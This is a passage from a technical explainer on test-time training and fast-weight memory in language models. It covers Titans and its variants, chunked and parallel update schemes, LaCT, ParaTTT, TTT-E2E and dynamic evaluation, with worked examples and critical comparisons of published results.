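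Most of MAC's loss in accuracy came from cutting the text into segments. In the masked-word test, the sequences had 128 tokens and MAC read them in segments of 32, while a standard BERT-style model could attend to the whole sequence. Without its memory, MAC filled in 5.2% of the words correctly, compared with 5.6% for the standard model. With the memory it reached 5.5%, making up most of the loss. Larger segments gave better results but saved much less computation. MAC adds retrieved vectors to each segment, so attention over a 256-token segment takes about as much computation as attention over 512 tokens, and a 512-token text has two such segments.

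In the film test, MAC didn't beat BERT4Rec, an established recommendation model. Adding the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the right film appears in the model's ranking, from 0.34 to 0.44, close to BERT4Rec's 0.45. But the share of cases with the right film in the top five rose only from 14.0% to 14.3%, compared with 17.6% for BERT4Rec. These two results are hard to reconcile, because a top-five share of 14% would normally keep the mean reciprocal rank below 0.3.

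In forecasting, the memory alone had about 1% lower error than iTransformer, a transformer designed for that task. In the original paper, its error on the same dataset was about 7% lower. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute their weaker results partly to how sensitive Titans is to its settings.

They also tried to isolate learning during use. After training the model on 30% of the news articles, they froze everything except the memory and kept updating it with the key-value loss. The scores changed only in the fourth decimal place for 50 passes over the data, then slowly got worse. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the model will improve if its Titans memory is left running. But the original claims concern memory within one text, and the outer loop never trained the memory for repeated passes over a whole collection, so the result doesn't contradict them.

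Overall, *Titans Revisited* supports the claim that the memory carries useful information between segments. It provides little evidence about long texts, because its sequences had at most 512 tokens, an eighth of the length Behrouz and colleagues trained on. Its language models were also very weak, with masked-word accuracy near 5%.

### Changing the loss, the forgetting or the solver

Titans is one point in a large space of possible designs. In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz and colleagues map this space with a framework called MIRAS, which describes a memory by its structure, its loss, its way of retaining old content and the algorithm that updates it. They start by writing an ordinary gradient step as a compromise:

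$$\min_{\Delta} \; g_t^\top \Delta + \frac{1}{2\eta} \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

Here Δ is the change to the weights, and $g_t$ is again the gradient of the loss on the new pair. The first term rewards learning the new pair, and the second penalizes moving away from the old memory. The best compromise is $\Delta = -\eta g_t$, the usual gradient step. A designer can replace either term.

| Design | Loss | Forgetting | Solver |
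|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Squared error on the current pair | None | Gradient descent |
| Titans | Same | Shrinks all weights | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Yaad | Squared for small errors, linear for large ones | Shrinks all weights | Gradient descent |
| Moneta | Third power of the error | Shrinks and rescales weights | Gradient descent |
| Memora | Squared error on the current pair | Keeps weights positive with a fixed sum | Gradient descent |
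| Mesa layer | Squared error on all pairs so far | Mild penalty on large weights | Exact solution |
| Atlas | Squared error on a window of recent pairs | Shrinks all weights | Muon |

Yaad, Moneta and Memora are the three models built to test MIRAS. Yaad limits the effect of outliers. If its threshold is 1, an error of 10 changes the memory no more than an error of 1 does, whereas in Titans it has ten times the effect. Moneta makes outliers matter more, because doubling the error quadruples the gradient. This is odd, since the paper introduces such losses by noting that squared error is sensitive to noise. Memora instead changes how the model forgets. Because its weights have a fixed sum, strengthening some weakens others.

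These changes haven't clearly improved on Titans. The main comparisons in *It's All Connected* leave Titans out, although the scores for the other baselines come from the Titans paper. With 760 million weights and the same amount of training text, the three models had WikiText perplexities of 21.0 to 22.3, worse than the 20.0 of Titans' memory alone. With 1.3 billion weights they reached 15.2 to 15.9, compared with 15.6 for Titans in *ATLAS*. None of the three uses momentum, so these comparisons may understate the benefit of the new losses. In an ablation of Yaad, returning to plain squared error lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing the forgetting lowered it by 3.4.

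The Mesa layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the solver. It keeps a single matrix but chooses the one that best fits every pair so far:

$$M_t = \arg\min_M \; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert M k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$$

In the earlier example with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the delta rule damaged the first value while writing the second. With a very small λ, the Mesa layer would find the matrix (2, −2.75), which returns both values. Behrouz and colleagues object in *ATLAS* that the exact solution is slow to train, works only for a matrix and gives old, irrelevant tokens as much weight as new ones. The accuracy gain also looks small. On the four benchmarks in *MesaNet* where a four-token window failed badly, the Mesa model averaged 40.6%, compared with 40.2% for DeltaNet and 42.2% for a transformer. Interference between similar keys may therefore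 not be the main limit on these memories.

Atlas is a compromise between fitting one pair and fitting them all. Each update uses the last *c* pairs, with a learned weight for each. In the same example, the first key now returns 0.68 instead of 2, and the next update would push that value back up if the first pair was still among the last *c*. Atlas also lengthens each key by adding products of its entries, so (*a*, *b*) becomes (1, *a*, *b*, *a*², *ab*, *b*²). With products of up to two entries, a key of length 64 would grow to 2,145 entries, which leaves room for many more keys that don't interfere. A matrix that takes these longer keys as input needs about 34 times as many weights, so some of the benefit would come from the larger state.

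The third change is Muon, a 2024 optimizer that evens out each update so that a few strong directions don't dominate. It seems to matter least of the three. In the 760-million-weight model, removing Muon lowered accuracy by 0.2 points but improved perplexity from 19.97 to 19.65. Cutting the window to one token raised perplexity to 21.98, and removing the longer keys raised it to 22.14.

With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, Atlas reached a WikiText perplexity of 14.97 and an average accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 15.60 and 56.8% for Titans' memory alone. Both were much worse than attention at finding facts in a given text. On six tests of this ability, a transformer averaged 53.6%, Atlas 43.7% and Titans 42.3%.

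## Making weight updates fast enough to train at scale

A memory that takes a gradient step after every token is slow to train, partly because each step can't start until the previous one finishes. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once, and a chain of small steps leaves most of that capacity unused.

Moving numbers between the processor and its memory takes time too. Suppose the fast weights are an *h* × *h* matrix and the program applies it to *b* tokens at once. In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) calculate the number of arithmetic operations for each byte moved:

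$$r = \frac{2h^2 b}{2h^2 + 4hb} = \frac{b}{1 + 2b/h}$$

Nvidia's H100 can do about 290 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. With *h* = 1,024 and one token at a time, the formula gives about 1 operation per byte, so the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time. Using 16 tokens at a time raises this to 15.5, about 5% of what the processor could do, and using 2,048 raises it to 410, enough to keep the processor busy. Zhang and colleagues report that many TTT layers run at less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed.

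When the memory is a single matrix, the program doesn't have to wait for one token's update before starting on the next. The delta rule multiplies the old matrix by a factor that depends only on the token's key and β, so the program can combine the factors of many tokens in advance and still get the exact result. This doesn't work for a deeper memory, because its gradients depend nonlinearly on the current weights.

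### Freezing the weights within a chunk

The usual solution is to split the text into chunks, which are blocks of consecutive tokens, and to compute every gradient in a chunk at the weights from its start, $W_s$:

$$W_t = W_s - \sum_{i=s+1}^{t} \eta_i \, \nabla \ell(W_s; k_i, v_i)$$

The program can now compute all these gradients at once and add them up. In Titans, momentum and forgetting still make each step depend on the previous one, but only through multiplication and addition, so Behrouz and colleagues use a parallel scan. If one token changes *S* to *aS* + *b* and the next changes *S* to *cS* + *d*, the two together change *S* to *caS* + (*cb* + *d*). The program can therefore merge the updates from neighboring tokens in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. For 64 tokens this takes about 6 rounds instead of 64 steps. The program still has to process the chunks in order.

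The drawback is that the gradients are out of date, so within a chunk the delta rule turns back into an additive write. The earlier one-weight memory starts at 0 and learns the value 0.8 for the key 1 with a learning rate of 0.25. If the same pair comes four times in a row, updating after each token gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. With frozen weights, every token's gradient is computed as if the memory were still empty, so each one adds 0.4 and the memory ends at 1.6, twice the right value.

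The outer loop limits the harm from this approximation, because it trains the slow weights with the same approximation and can make the steps smaller. But the model then depends on the chunk size it was trained with. In *TNT*, Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025) took a Titans model trained with chunks of 64 tokens and tested it at different chunk sizes. It predicted best at 64, even though smaller chunks would have given it gradients computed from more recent weights.

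TNT is a training method that combines both sizes. A global memory reads the text in chunks of 2,048 tokens or more, while local memories use small chunks. Because the local memories return to their starting values at regular intervals, the program can process many stretches of text at once. A short second stage of training then adapts the local memories to even smaller chunks. Models trained up to 17 times faster with TNT than with the most accurate ordinary Titans setup. Li and colleagues, who include all three designers of Titans, acknowledge that deep memories generally don't yet match the best transformers.

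### Larger chunks and a larger memory

LaCT (large-chunk test-time training), by Zhang and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. It uses chunks of 2,048 to one million tokens and reaches up to 70% of the peak speed of an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The memory's weights change once per chunk, and every token in the chunk reads the weights from before that change, so the memory gives a token no information about its own chunk. For text, LaCT provides that information through sliding-window attention, with a window as long as a chunk.

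Updating the fast weights less often makes a large memory practical. In LaCT, they can make up 40% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs. LaCT's language models had 760 million and 3 billion weights and were trained on sequences of 32,768 tokens. They predicted late tokens better and retrieved more than DeltaNet and gated linear attention (a matrix memory with forgetting), both of which had the same attention window as LaCT.

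The larger memory seems to explain this better than the chunks do. With a linear memory, LaCT did worse on text than gated linear attention with a memory of the same size. It did better only with a nonlinear memory six times as large and the Muon optimizer. On images, however, large chunks beat a token-by-token memory of equal size at drawing an object from a new angle, perhaps because a set of photographs has no natural order that chunking could lose.

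LaCT's speed advantage over attention depends on sequence length. At 32,768 tokens, the 3-billion-weight version with Muon trained on 4,300 tokens per second, compared with 4,100 for the transformer and 5,100 for DeltaNet. With 196,000 image tokens, a smaller LaCT model processed its input in 1.4 seconds, while full attention took 16.1.

### Keeping each token's own settings

LaCT gives each token its own learning rate but averages the momentum factors over the chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* introduces E²-TTT, which keeps separate momentum and forgetting factors for each token with little overhead. These factors are single numbers that don't depend on the fast weights, so the program can compute in advance how much each gradient will contribute at the end of the chunk.

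Suppose a chunk has two tokens, the momentum factor is 0.5, and the memory keeps 0.9 of its weights at each step. After the second step, 0.9 of the first gradient remains and momentum adds another 0.5 of it, for a total of 1.4. The second gradient counts once. Adding 1.4 times the first gradient to the second therefore gives the same result as taking two separate steps. The method still computes both gradients from the frozen weights, though, so only the way it combines them is exact.

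The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens, in sequences of about 2,000 tokens and chunks of 512. The table shows accuracy on a simple needle test for three update rules in the same architecture.

| Update rule | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E²-TTT | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| E²-TTT with averaged factors | 25.2% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
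| LaCT's rule | 99.8% | 99.2% | 51.6% | 0.0% |

Averaging the factors ruined retrieval but barely changed the average score on common-sense questions (53.8% instead of 53.6%). The researchers conclude that the per-token factors produce good retrieval both within and beyond the training length. The LaCT result contradicts the claim about retrieval within the training length, because LaCT's rule also averages its momentum and still found nearly every needle at 2,000 tokens. The claim about longer texts has stronger support, although training on texts of four chunks is a hard test for LaCT, which Zhang and colleagues trained on much longer texts. On retrieval from real documents, E²-TTT averaged 43.6%, LaCT 36.7% and a transformer 53.3%.

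### Correcting the gradients in rounds

In *ParaTTT*, Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) try to recover the fresh gradients themselves. The program starts with a guess at the gradients for the whole text. Given that guess, a scan produces the weights at every token, and the program can recompute all the gradients at those weights in parallel. Then it repeats the procedure. A simplified version for the memory that sees the same pair four times looks like this:

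| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (same as one chunk) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Round 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Round 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Round 4 (same as token by token) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Each round makes at least one more token exact. Making every token exact could take as many rounds as there are tokens, which would be too slow, but the estimates usually get close much sooner, and the main models use two rounds. ParaTTT needs estimates only for the memory's hidden layers, because the output layer is linear and can be computed exactly with the same shortcut as the delta rule. When the model generates text, it produces tokens one at a time anyway, so it makes exact updates.

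In a test with a random memory and 4,096 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as TTT-MLP with chunks of about five tokens and took 1/32 of the time. A full model with 340 million weights trained 4.9 times as fast as one with TTT-MLP, which normally uses chunks of 16 tokens. The full model was still only about a third as fast as models with a matrix memory.

With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, ParaTTT had a WikiText perplexity of 15.2, compared with 15.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 15.0 for a transformer. On needle tests of 4,000 tokens, ParaTTT scored 53.8%, Gated DeltaNet 50.8% and the transformer 78.1%. At 16,000 tokens, ParaTTT fell slightly behind Gated DeltaNet. ParaTTT's gains over Gated DeltaNet are small for a method that takes about three times as long to train. Loo and colleagues gave the models equal amounts of text rather than equal computation, so a Gated DeltaNet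 that trained for as long might well have caught up.

### One memory for all layers

The designs so far give each layer its own memory. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, all layers read and write one shared pool of small networks, and a trained router picks a network for each read and write. The memory works in chunks of 4,096 tokens, as in LaCT. At the end of each chunk, the program sums the gradients from all layers and makes one update. A shallow layer can then read what a deep layer wrote in the previous chunk, which is impossible with separate memories.

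Sharing also speeds up training, because a GPU handles one large update more efficiently than many small ones. The 760-million-weight model reached the final training loss of a LaCT-style model in 1,540 hours on H100s, 15% fewer than the LaCT-style model took.

It is less certain whether sharing improves memory. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests of up to 32,000 tokens, the 760-million-weight model with sharing averaged 27.9%, compared with 25.7% for the same design with separate memories and 34.2% for a transformer. But the whole gain over separate memories comes from the 4,000-token tests, which fit in a single chunk, so the memory hasn't stored anything by the time the model answers. Excluding those tests, the averages are 19.1% with sharing and 19.2% with separate memories. At 124 million weights, sharing does help on the longer tests, raising the score from 8.6% to 11.8%.

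The memory also contributes little to prediction. When the researchers stopped all writes in the 124-million-weight model, its loss rose by only 0.008. Beyond 32,000 tokens, every model with a fixed-size state retrieved no better than it would have with its attention window alone.

### Following a series of swaps

Chunks also affect what a model can compute. State tracking means working out the current state of something from a series of changes. Suppose five cups hold balls numbered 1 to 5, in order. Swapping the contents of the first two cups, and then of the second and third, gives 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Reversing the order of the swaps gives 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. The order matters here, unlike in parity, which depends only on how many 1s there are. According to *M²RNN* (2026), tracking chess moves and evaluating programs are at least as hard as following such rearrangements of five objects.

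A person can follow any number of swaps by remembering the current arrangement. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps in one pass, however many swaps there are. Theorists have shown that this limits it to problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, a class called TC⁰, unless it writes out intermediate steps. Following swaps of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, as is usually assumed, no transformer can follow an unlimited number of swaps in a single pass.

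The Titans paper states in Theorem 4.1 that Titans can solve problems beyond the complexity class TC⁰, while transformers, DeltaNet and recurrent models with simpler forgetting rules cannot. The original version of the paper gives no proof, so readers cannot check whether the reasoning applies to the chunked model that Behrouz and colleagues trained.

Suppose the matrix is the single row (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Under the delta rule, writing the value 0 under the key (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 with β = 2 swaps the first two entries exactly, giving (2, 1, 3, 4, 5). A similar write then swaps the second and third entries, giving (2, 3, 1, 4, 5). But if both writes fall in the same chunk, the program computes each change from the original row and adds the two changes together. The result is (2, 2, 2, 4, 5), whichever swap came first.

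The example also casts doubt on the theorem's claim about DeltaNet. A single matrix can track swaps if β can reach 2, so the stated limit can hold only for versions with a smaller range, such as the usual 0 to 1. The proof by Peng and colleagues that RWKV-7 can recognize any regular language also covers this task, since five balls have only 120 possible arrangements. Tracking swaps therefore doesn't require a nonlinear memory, though one may be sufficient.

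Behrouz and colleagues note in an appendix that Titans' updates are linear within a chunk and nonlinear only between chunks. Any extra power from nonlinear updates must therefore come from the steps between chunks. With a fixed chunk size, the number of those steps still grows with the text, so the theorem could hold for the chunked model. Other layers might compute the combined effect of each chunk's swaps, which the memory might then apply. That would need a separate proof, which would have little bearing on short texts. A 4,096-token training sequence has only 64 of these steps with chunks of 64, and one with chunks of 4,096. The original paper reports no experiments on swaps.

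M²RNN makes a nonlinear update at every token, but Loo and colleagues point out that it has to go back to processing tokens one after another.

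## Training the model on its own context by next-token prediction

The memories described so far learn to return a value when given a key, and the outer loop has to find keys and values that make this training useful for prediction. A model can instead train directly on predicting each next token in the text it reads, exactly as it did in pretraining, because the text contains the right answers. TTT-E2E, which Tandon and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is a transformer with sliding-window attention that takes gradient steps on its own next-token loss as it reads.

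### Dynamic evaluation

Training a model on a text during use is an older idea called dynamic evaluation. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) credits it to a 2010 paper by Mikolov and colleagues. The program splits a text into short segments. The model predicts the first segment with its trained weights, the program updates the weights with a gradient step on the loss, and the model predicts the next segment with the new weights. The losses fairly measure prediction because the model always predicts a segment before training on it. Krause and colleagues also pulled the weights slightly back towards their trained values at every step, so that older segments gradually lost influence.

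Adding this training to a strong recurrent network lowered perplexity from 57.7 to 51.1 on newspaper articles and from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2. WikiText-2 keeps its Wikipedia articles in their original order, so what the model learns from one article can help it predict the next.

*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied the method to Transformer-XL, an early transformer for long texts. Clark, Guu and colleagues (2022) report in *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* that the method lowered Transformer-XL's perplexity on a larger Wikipedia dataset from 18.1 to 16.4, but the model ran at a third of its normal speed. Each text being processed also needed its own copy of the changing weights.

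Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, tested when updating the weights is worth the extra computation. They ran models with up to 1 billion weights on 100 books in a row. In a typical run, dynamic evaluation lowered the total loss by 1.3%, or by 2.0% if the weights returned to their starting values at each new book. The updates helped most when the books differed from the training data. For a model already trained on many similar books, a longer attention window was a better use of the same computation.

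Current models can benefit too. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) gave three ordinary transformers a 2,000-token window and updated their weights with one gradient step every 128 tokens. The updates lowered their loss on books by 5–8%. One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, reached a loss of 2.92, compared with 3.09 when it had frozen weights and a 32,000-token window. That comparison is a weak test, though, because the longer window barely helped the frozen model. The updates also didn't help models answer questions about text outside the window.

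Two hybrid models with Gated DeltaNet layers gained less than 1%. Saka concludes that those layers already do most of the adapting. This is plausible, but the hybrids are from newer Qwen generations, so other differences in their training may also help explain the small gains.

### Training the starting weights for what comes after

Ordinary training optimizes a model's weights to predict well when they stay fixed. Dynamic evaluation then updates those weights, even though they weren't trained to be updated. TTT-E2E uses nearly the same updates but trains the starting weights to predict well after they are updated.

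The inner loop divides a text of *T* tokens into chunks of *b* tokens. Write $\ell_t(W)$ for the next-token loss on token *t* with fast weights *W*. After chunk *i*, the model makes one update:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{chunk } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

The outer loop adds up the same losses, each at the weights that the model had when it made the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i} \; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{chunk } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

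The ordinary training goal differs only in using $W_0$ instead of $W_{i-1}$ in the second formula. The method is called "end-to-end" because the inner loop trains on the model's actual prediction loss and the outer loop trains on the loss after the updates.

A model with one weight $w$ shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose it sees two equally common kinds of text. Text A has the loss $w^2$, so its best weight is 0, and text B has the loss $4(w-1)^2$, so its best weight is 1. The model takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 on whichever text it gets. That step moves the weight 20% of the way to its best value for A but 80% of the way for B, because B's loss is steeper.

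| How training chose the start | Starting weight | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the loss before the step | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| For the loss after the step, first-order shortcut | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.100 |
| For the loss after the step, exact | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 |

The best starting weights are close to the weights that best fit text A, because the model learns A slowly and can learn B in a single step. If the model never updates, these starting weights are much worse than the ordinary ones.

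To find it, the outer loop needs the slope of the final loss with respect to the starting weight. If *w′* is the weight after the step, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\,\ell(w')}{dw} = \ell'(w')\left(1 - \eta\, \ell''(w)\right).$$

The second derivative ℓ″ appears because the step contains a gradient, which is what "gradients of gradients" means. The factor in brackets is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the outer loop gives less weight to errors that the inner loop will soon fix. In a real model, the outer loop has to carry such terms back through every update the inner loop makes on the text.

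MAML, a 2017 method by Finn, Abbeel and Levine, popularized learning a starting point in this way. They also proposed a version that reduces computation by setting the second derivatives to zero, as in the middle row of the table. According to *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026), this shortcut can slow training and make the trained model worse.

*GradLev* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses a first-order rule to train a model that updates its weights after every token. During training, a second network predicts the gradients for all tokens at once, so the program doesn't have to wait for each update. The finished model computes its own gradients without the second network. With 300 million weights, it reached a loss of 2.5707, compared with 2.5726 for updates every 256 tokens and 2.5733 for no updates. These gains are tiny, perhaps because only the last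 MLP changed and the contexts had only 1,024 tokens.

The starting weights can also be trained for a task other than predicting the text that comes next. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses an inner loop that trains the model on its earlier attempts at a problem and an outer loop that rewards the final solution the updated model writes.

### How much the preparation matters

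Tandon and colleagues first tested their method on a small transformer with no attention, which can use only the current token to predict the next. They updated its weights after every token in texts of 128 tokens. The updates helped only slightly when the model started from ordinary weights, but when it started from prepared weights, it predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

The earlier paper by Clark and colleagues reports a less extreme result. They added a small updatable network after the last layer of a 121-million-weight transformer. Perplexity was 25.1 without the addition, 24.1 when the network was updated only during use, and 22.4 when training had prepared it for the updates. Ordinary dynamic evaluation, which updates every weight in the transformer, also reached 22.4. With preparation, then, updating a few layers worked as well as updating the whole network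 and took much less computation. The benefit shrank in their early experiments with bigger models.

TTT-E2E places the MLPs whose weights change between attention layers instead of after the last one. Tandon and colleagues found this placement critical for keeping the gain as models get larger.

### Reading 128K tokens

The main version uses an attention window of 8K tokens and chunks of 1K, where K is 1,024. A text of 128K tokens therefore has 128 chunks, and the model makes 128 updates. Each takes the following steps:

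1. The model reads a chunk with its current weights and predicts every token from the ones before it.
2. The program averages the 1,024 losses and sends the gradient back from the output through the last quarter of the blocks, where it stops.
3. One MLP in each of those blocks takes a gradient step.
4. The model moves on to the next chunk with the changed MLPs.

From the ninth chunk on, the window no longer reaches the start of the text. Any information the model still uses from the start has to come through the MLPs or through the vectors of later tokens whose windows included it. The last of the 128 updates affects only what the model reads or writes afterwards.

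As in LaCT, the window must be at least as long as a chunk. Chunks longer than 1K made predictions clearly worse, while those shorter than 1K made training unstable and used the hardware inefficiently.

Attention, normalization and embedding weights stay fixed while the model reads, because updating them destabilized the outer loop. Each block with an MLP that changes also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. To keep the total number of weights the same, Tandon and colleagues made the MLPs throughout the network narrower.

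When the model writes, it trains on its own output after every 1K tokens. In a limited test, the 3-billion-weight model continued books for 8K tokens, and its continuations were more predictable to a separate 8-billion-weight Qwen model than those from full attention. Predictable text can still be bad, but the researchers also read about 20 samples and found them reasonable.

### From key-value binding to next-token prediction

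TTT-E2E can also be reached from the other direction, by starting with LaCT and changing one thing at a time. Tandon and colleagues did this with 760-million-weight models and texts of 8K tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention, no updates | 2.827 |
| LaCT, with key-value binding | 2.818 |
| Same, reading with the key and the old weights | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss, small memories in every block | 2.806 |
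| TTT-E2E: next-token loss, full MLPs in the last quarter of blocks | 2.805 |

Replacing the key-value loss accounts for most of the improvement. It lowers the next-token loss by 0.013, while adding LaCT's memory lowers it by 0.009. In all, TTT-E2E has about 2% lower perplexity than the model without updates.

The last step barely changes the loss, but it increases the state from 18 million to 88 million weights and halves the time needed to process a text. Most of the compute for an update goes to sending the gradient back through the network, so updating large MLPs in a few blocks takes less compute than updating small ones in every block.

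With 8K texts and an 8K window, attention can see the whole text, so this comparison cannot show the value of a larger state, but longer texts do. In a 24-block model, updating only the last one or three blocks didn't keep up with full attention as the context grew. Updating six did, and updating twelve worked about as well.

The models in this comparison also train on the same amount of text, but not for the same amount of time. TTT-E2E trains 3.4 times more slowly at this length. A plain transformer could train on more text in the same time, and would very likely gain more than 0.022 from it.

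### Results at longer contexts

The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues pretrained each design on web text at 8K tokens, then made five versions by training it further on books at lengths from 8K to 128K. At each length, they compared the average loss with that of a full-attention transformer.

TTT-E2E kept about the same lead over full attention at every context length. The competing designs did worse relative to full attention as the context grew. These included Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet combined with sliding windows, LaCT, and a model with full attention in one layer out of six. At 128K tokens, the model with only sliding windows did worst, and adding the weight updates to it gave the best result.

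TTT-E2E predicted better than full attention throughout the text, but most of its average lead came from earlier tokens, and near the end the two were almost equal. Matching full attention there with an 8K window is still a strong result. However, full attention was far better on needle tests, which measure exact recall.

Memory limits only partly explain why most competing designs got worse at longer contexts. Beyond 32K tokens, the losses of Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet, LaCT and the model with only sliding windows rose in absolute terms, which extra context alone shouldn't cause. Tandon and colleagues attribute the rise to noisier training, since each training step included fewer texts when the texts were longer. Full attention, TTT-E2E and the model with some full-attention layers had the same problem but gained enough from the longer context to make up for it. Some of the gap at 128K may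 therefore come from this training setup.

### Faster reading and slower training

On an H100, TTT-E2E processed 128K tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a blog post about the same work, reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens. The speedup grows with length because TTT-E2E's work per token stays constant while full attention's increases. Loss was measured only up to 128K tokens, so the result at 2 million covers speed but not prediction quality.

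*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang et al., 2026) estimates that the MLPs that TTT-E2E updates in the 3-billion-weight model take up 1.3 GB per text, on top of 2.5 GB for the keys and values of an 8K-token window. At a context length of 8K tokens, TTT-E2E therefore needs about 52% more memory than full attention. At 128K, by the same arithmetic, full attention needs 40 GB for its cache, while TTT-E2E still needs 3.8 GB in total.

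The main weakness of TTT-E2E is its training speed. It trained 1.2 times as fast as full attention at 128K tokens but 3.4 times slower at 8K, and most pretraining uses short texts. One reason is that the standard fast program for attention doesn't support gradients of gradients. Another is that storing the weights from every update would take too much memory, so TTT-E2E recomputes some of them during training, and has to recompute more as texts get longer.

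Tandon and colleagues suggest writing a new attention program or starting from a transformer already trained in the ordinary way. The second option could save much more time, because the slow procedure would be used for only a small part of training. But it depends on whether a short final stage can prepare weights that ordinary training has already set.

### Continual learning or a new architecture

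Tandon and colleagues present TTT-E2E as a form of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment, rather than as a new architecture. Their best evidence is that without the weight updates, the modified network has a loss of 2.825, almost the same as an ordinary transformer's 2.827, so the extra MLPs alone barely lower the loss.

The TTT-E2E paper also distinguishes its method from the usual work on continual learning, where retraining a chatbot changes it for everyone at once. A person's brain learns from that person's own life, and people keep learning while they use what they know. Similarly, TTT-E2E produces separate weights for each text and uses each prediction as both a test and a training example. NVIDIA compares this method to a brain and retrieval from stored documents to a notepad, which remains useful when details matter.

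As the researchers acknowledge, TTT-E2E can equally be described as an architecture, namely a recurrent network whose state is a set of MLPs and whose update rule is gradient descent. NVIDIA introduces the method by complaining that, unlike a smart co-worker, language models repeat their mistakes and need users to paste in the same context again. TTT-E2E might help with this within one long session, but its changes are temporary, so it won't help in the next one.

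### A lead before the first update

The most puzzling result is that TTT-E2E predicts better than full attention even in the first 1K tokens, before any update has stored information about the text in its weights. We would expect the opposite from the one-weight example, where the prepared start was worse until the model took a step.

Tandon and colleagues suggest that prediction is easier for TTT-E2E's weights than for those of a transformer with full attention, which uses the same weights at every position in the text and so needs them to work well everywhere. TTT-E2E uses its starting weights to predict only the first chunk, then updates them for each later chunk. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because every later update builds on the starting weights, which limits how far they can specialize in the first chunk.

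Lee and colleagues read the losses off the published graph and found that TTT-E2E's lead stays roughly constant over the first 8K tokens, where the attention window still covers all the earlier text. Their own method's lead over an ordinary transformer grows as it reads. In that method, a transformer makes extra passes over each block of 256 tokens to improve its stored keys and values. They also point out that TTT-E2E has a larger state than the transformer it competes with. The larger state could help after the first update, but it can't explain a lead that exists before the state has stored anything.

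The updates can still be useful if the lead is constant. If the starting weights are specialized for the beginning of a text, the model would probably fall behind without the updates. But some of what the updates do could be the same for every text, such as a shift from weights that suit openings to weights that suit later passages. Researchers could test this by updating the model on one book and measuring its loss on the later chapters of another. If much of the benefit remained, the MLPs would be storing less about the text than we would infer from the average losses.

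## Adding weight updates to models that are already trained

A new design pretrained from scratch has to compete with models that cost far more to train. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 90 times as many as Tandon and colleagues used for their largest TTT-E2E models. Converting an existing model avoids most of the cost of pretraining. Researchers add weight updates to a trained transformer, then briefly continue its training so that the slow weights learn to work with the updates. The group behind Hope has also converted Llama models.

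Converted models are harder to test fairly because they have had more training than the originals and also update their weights as they read. To find out what the updates contribute, researchers need a control copy of the original that gets the same further training but does not update its weights as it reads.

### Turning part of an MLP into memory

Many memory designs replace attention or add new layers. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Place Test-Time Training* that both are risky in a trained model, because its abilities depend on attention and new layers start with random weights that conflict with the trained ones. Their method, In-Place TTT, instead updates a matrix the model already has.

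In the models they converted, each MLP has three matrices. Two of them turn a token's vector *h* into a longer vector *z*, and the third, called the down-projection, turns *z* into the output:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\, h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, h), \qquad o = W_{\text{down}}\, z$$

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function. In every sixth layer, $W_{\text{down}}$ becomes a fast weight. Each chunk of text then takes three steps:

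1. The model reads the chunk with the current $W_{\text{down}}$.
2. For each token, the program computes a target *v* from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including those that come next. (An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input.) A small trained filter mixes the embeddings, and a trained matrix transforms the result.
3. The program adds $\eta \sum v z^\top$ to $W_{\text{down}}$, and the model moves on to the next chunk.

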